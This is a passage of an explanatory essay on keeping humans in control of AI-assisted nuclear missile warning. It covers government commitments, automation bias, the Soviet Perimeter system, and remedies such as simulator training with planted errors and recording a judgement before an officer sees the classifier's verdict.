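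In a 2022 working paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States committed to keeping people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea joined neither statement. The statements are not legally binding and include no way to verify compliance.

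The American–Chinese statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it would allow a computer to assess a missile warning without human involvement. The 2022 commitment also covers the information behind the decision. It therefore seems to require a person in the warning chain, but that person could comply by approving whatever the classifier reported.

A promise of human control rules out a launch by computer alone and gives someone a chance to object, but it does not ensure that the person's judgement is independent. In the earlier worked example, an "attack" output meant about a 6 per cent chance of a real attack. If an officer reaches the same conclusion from separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20, the chance rises to 57 per cent. If the officer agrees only because of the classifier, the chance stays at 6 per cent, although leaders may think that two judgements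 support the warning. Williams similarly calls questions of human control "insufficient", because it is unclear what meaningful control would be if leaders relied on AI-generated assessments.

The Soviet Perimeter system shows how narrow a human role can be. Accounts differ, but Horowitz and colleagues describe a network that Soviet leaders could activate in a crisis. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion and it had lost contact with the General Staff, it would transfer launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. Those officers would still have made the final decision, but without contact with their usual superiors and on evidence from automatic sensors.

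Governments may also have a motive to break their promises of human control. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked British members of parliament and members of the public about hypothetical Russian threats during an invasion of Estonia. They found some evidence, though inconsistent, that automated nuclear threats were more credible or effective than threats that left the launch to people. The experiments concerned launching rather than warning, but they suggest that governments could feel pressure to break such promises in a confrontation.

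### Ways to keep operators alert

Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision urging states to train personnel to reduce automation bias. There is less evidence about which remedies work than about the bias itself.

Showing officers the raw data would help only if they could use it. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations of an AI's advice sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the advice was easy compared with doing the whole task alone. An officer would struggle to check a table of infrared readings, but could quickly check a list of radars that should have detected the missiles by now. The rules must also allow officers to act on such evidence, unlike the rules Petrov worked under in 1983.

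Simulator training with planted errors could give officers experience of machine failure that a reliable classifier rarely would. An officer who serves for two years has about an 18 per cent chance of facing a failure that occurs on average once a decade, but would face 24 planted errors in that time if the simulator included one a month. Lyell and Coiera's finding that people make fewer automation-bias errors when a system's accuracy varies indirectly supports such training. Horowitz and colleagues report that Patriot operators now train on scenarios like the shootdowns of 2003, which shows that the Army considers this training useful but not how well it works.

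Instructors would need to include scenarios in which a suspicious-looking attack is real, or officers might learn to reject every alarm. They would also have to keep the exercises off the live consoles, because officers who faced a planted alarm there every month would have good reason to assume that a real one was planted too. The independent "fail-safe reviews" of nuclear systems that Williams recommends could also measure how often crews catch planted errors.

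Showing the classifier's result only after the officer has recorded a judgement has more direct support. According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. It does not eliminate it, though. Participants in both aircraft experiments gave their own answer first, and the public still switched to wrong advice about 18 per cent of the time.

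A one-minute delay would use about 7 per cent of a 15-minute warning, and a much larger share of the warning of a missile from a nearby submarine. Officers could take reversible precautions during that minute, such as sending bomber crews to their aircraft. They would also need evidence of their own, such as data from the direct sensor links at Strategic Air Command, because the classifier's verdict alone would give them nothing to assess during the delay.
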